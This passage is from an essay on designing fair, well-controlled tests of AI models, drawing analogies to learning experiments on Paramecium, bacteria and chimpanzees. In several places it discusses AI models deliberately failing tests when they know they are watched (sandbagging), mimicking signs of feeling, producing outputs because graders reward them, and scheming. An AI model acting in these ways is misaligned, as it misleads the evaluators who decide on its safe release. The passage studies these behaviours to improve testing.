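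The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a related difficulty the "gaming problem". In a piece carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023), they describe how a system without feelings could use human writing to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them. It need not intend to deceive anyone. A system could also mimic evidence of learning, since textbooks describe how conditioned animals behave.

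One remedy is to control the model's training data. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) compares this to raising newborn chicks among only slow or only fast objects to find out what their vision needs to develop. Researchers can do this with small models, but the most capable ones need so much text and computing power that training a second one for comparison is rarely practical.

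Testers can copy a model exactly, which is the greatest advantage of working with models. But a model usually picks its words partly at random, so testers have to compare repeated runs rather than single replies, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out. Even a thousand runs of one model show precisely how it responds to a given prompt but very little about other models, just as more cells from one of Gelber's dishes would have told her little about other cultures.

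A model's test scores may not show much about the same model in a different set-up. Bugaud found that one small model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on how much of its history it was given and how many moves it had to choose at once. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as describing the model and its interface together.

The comparison with rodents has another weakness. Bugaud showed each task in three different views and counted only the best one, which inflates scores just as picking the best prompt does. If a model's true success rate on some task is 80% in every view, the best of three views with ten trials each will average about 90%. The whole lead of Claude Opus 4.7 over the rodents is under eight points, so it could come from this choice. (The rodent figures are also approximations from published experiments with different procedures.)

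Testers can question a model, unlike a cell, but its answers can be weak evidence. In Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, Birch warns that if a system says it is in pain, "we can't simply infer that there is any actual pain", because it may be repeating what people find satisfying. A model's reports of how it solved a problem are more useful because testers can compare them with its answers. Mitchell's group asked models to solve puzzles with coloured grids and to state the rule. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for people.

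The rules the models stated nearly always matched the grids they produced, even when the grids were wrong, and Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules reflect how the models produced the grids. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model could find a grid some other way and then state a rule that fits it. A better test would be to ask some copies of the model only for the grid and others only for the rule, many times each, and see whether the mistakes still match.

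A tester may have to hide the hypothesis from a model, especially when testing conduct, whereas a biologist never has to hide it from a *Paramecium*. The forum post *Stated values, revealed habits* suggests asking whether the model would score better if it knew it was in a test. Knowing wouldn't help with a maths problem, but it might make a large difference with an ethical dilemma. This question is a good rough guide to where controls from cell biology are enough. The exception is a model that hides its abilities, which could fail the maths problem on purpose if it knew it was being tested.

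Training for high scores also makes apes a closer comparison than cells. Hennessey's cells received no reward for appearing to learn, but Terrace came to suspect that Nim produced strings of signs because signing brought food and tickles, whether or not the signs meant anything. Developers likewise reward models for outputs that graders like.

Cells and models differ partly in how much a tester can find out about their history. Gelber used cells of a single mating type so that they could not reproduce sexually during her experiments, but she could not know everything they or their ancestors had been exposed to. A developer can search a model's training text for a test question, and can often test an earlier version as an untrained control. Outside testers usually have neither the text nor the earlier version, so they may know less about a model's past than Gelber knew about her cells' past.

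Rane and colleagues consider the objection that language models are too unlike any organism for the comparison to be worth making. They reply that researchers have already adapted their methods to very different animals. This is a good defence of the logic of controls, since Rescorla's argument for uncorrelated stimuli doesn't depend on the subject having nerves or even being alive. It is a weaker defence of particular tests, which may rely on facts about animals that aren't true of models.

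### Fair tests for different kinds of system

Jensen complained that researchers overestimated *Paramecium* by applying concepts from animal research to it, but Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, worries that experiments modelled on animal research lead researchers to underestimate microbes. For example, the marine bacterium *Pseudoalteromonas haloplanktis* appears to follow swimming algae by reversing direction, where many other bacteria would tumble at random. An experimenter who left out the algae would never see this and might conclude that the bacterium can't do it. Sims recommends watching an organism in its natural surroundings, then including as few features of those surroundings as possible in the experiment.

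The limit on features exists because each one can add a confound, and the algae may have done so. Adding algae makes the test fairer, but according to simulations that Sims cites, water currents around a swimming alga could make the bacteria seem to track it. A bead of the same size, moved through the water at the same speed, would be a useful control because it would make similar currents without releasing nutrients.

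Millière and Rathkopf make a similar criticism of AI tests in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). One mistake they describe is treating every failure as evidence of a lack of ability, when something irrelevant to the ability may have caused it. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

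The other mistake is to dismiss a model's success because the model achieved it differently from a person. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general method can still add. It is the same mistake to define learning as a change in synapses, because that rules out learning in *Paramecium*, a single cell with no synapses, however its behavior changes with experience.

It isn't always obvious which demands are irrelevant. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles (if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?), then repeated them with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Mitchell takes this as a sign that the models' reasoning by analogy is not robust. The researchers who had reported the original success replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without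 a tool. Both sides could learn more by asking the models which letter follows a given one in the scrambled alphabet. Failing the analogy shows little about a model's reasoning if it can't answer that simpler question, but counting is a poor explanation for the failure if it can.

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) argues that crows and octopuses lead such different lives that no fixed test would suit both, but that one can still ask how well each responds to the information that matters to it. So tests can be fair without being identical, provided that the demands unrelated to the ability being tested are about equal. A dog can hear a bell, a *Stentor* can feel a tap and a model can read a label, and the experimenter can test in each case whether the response depends on what the signal predicts.

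Appeals to fairness can also become an excuse for poor results, much like claims that an ability was badly elicited. A safeguard is to give the same help in every condition. If extra instructions raise a model's score as much with shuffled labels as with correct ones, they have made the task easier without revealing any learning from the labels.

### What each mistake costs

If Gershman and colleagues are wrong about Gelber, biologists may spend years looking for the molecules behind an apparent memory that was really an effect of leftover food. Something similar happened when several laboratories reported that they could transfer memories between animals by injecting or feeding them material from trained ones. Careful replications failed, and the research died out, although a few groups have recently returned to the idea. If Gershman and colleagues are right, the field has already made the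 opposite mistake by neglecting Gelber's findings for decades. Both mistakes set research back, but biologists can correct them because the cells will still be available to study.

With models, a testing mistake can lead to a decision that is hard to undo. If testers wrongly reject the claim that a model could help with an attack, the developer may release it, and cannot recall the weights once it has published them. Wrongly accepting the claim keeps a useful model from people who would have benefited, and repeated false alarms make people more likely to ignore the next warning. Doubting a claim is therefore not always the cautious choice. It is cautious when the claim is reassuring, such as that a model always obeys a shutdown command, because the dangerous mistake is then to accept the claim when it is false.

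Let p be the probability, after testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. Let L be the cost of releasing it if it does, and D the cost of holding it back if it doesn't. Holding it back is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + L).

If L is 49 times D, the threshold is 2%. Suppose testers initially think it 20% likely that the model has the ability. They run a test with a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the model fails. The probability falls to 5%. A biologist with that result could reasonably write that a cell probably can't learn, but the developer should not yet release the model. (In practice the developer can also run a better test or release the model with restrictions.)

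Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that testers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are high. They are right about how to estimate the probability that a model is scheming, since fear of a disaster doesn't make scheming more likely. But the stakes should affect how low that probability must be before the model is released. Testers can therefore say that the evidence for a danger is poor and still recommend waiting.

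They also concede that the comparison with apes fails when it comes to time. Models improve every few months, so a study that includes every possible control may come out too late to matter. This may concede too much, because raising another chimpanzee takes years, while many controls on a model need only another set of prompts, which a tester can often run in hours. Controls take longer when they need a new model, a realistic simulation or experts to check the answers, and a developer may then have to choose between delaying the release and deciding on it without those controls.
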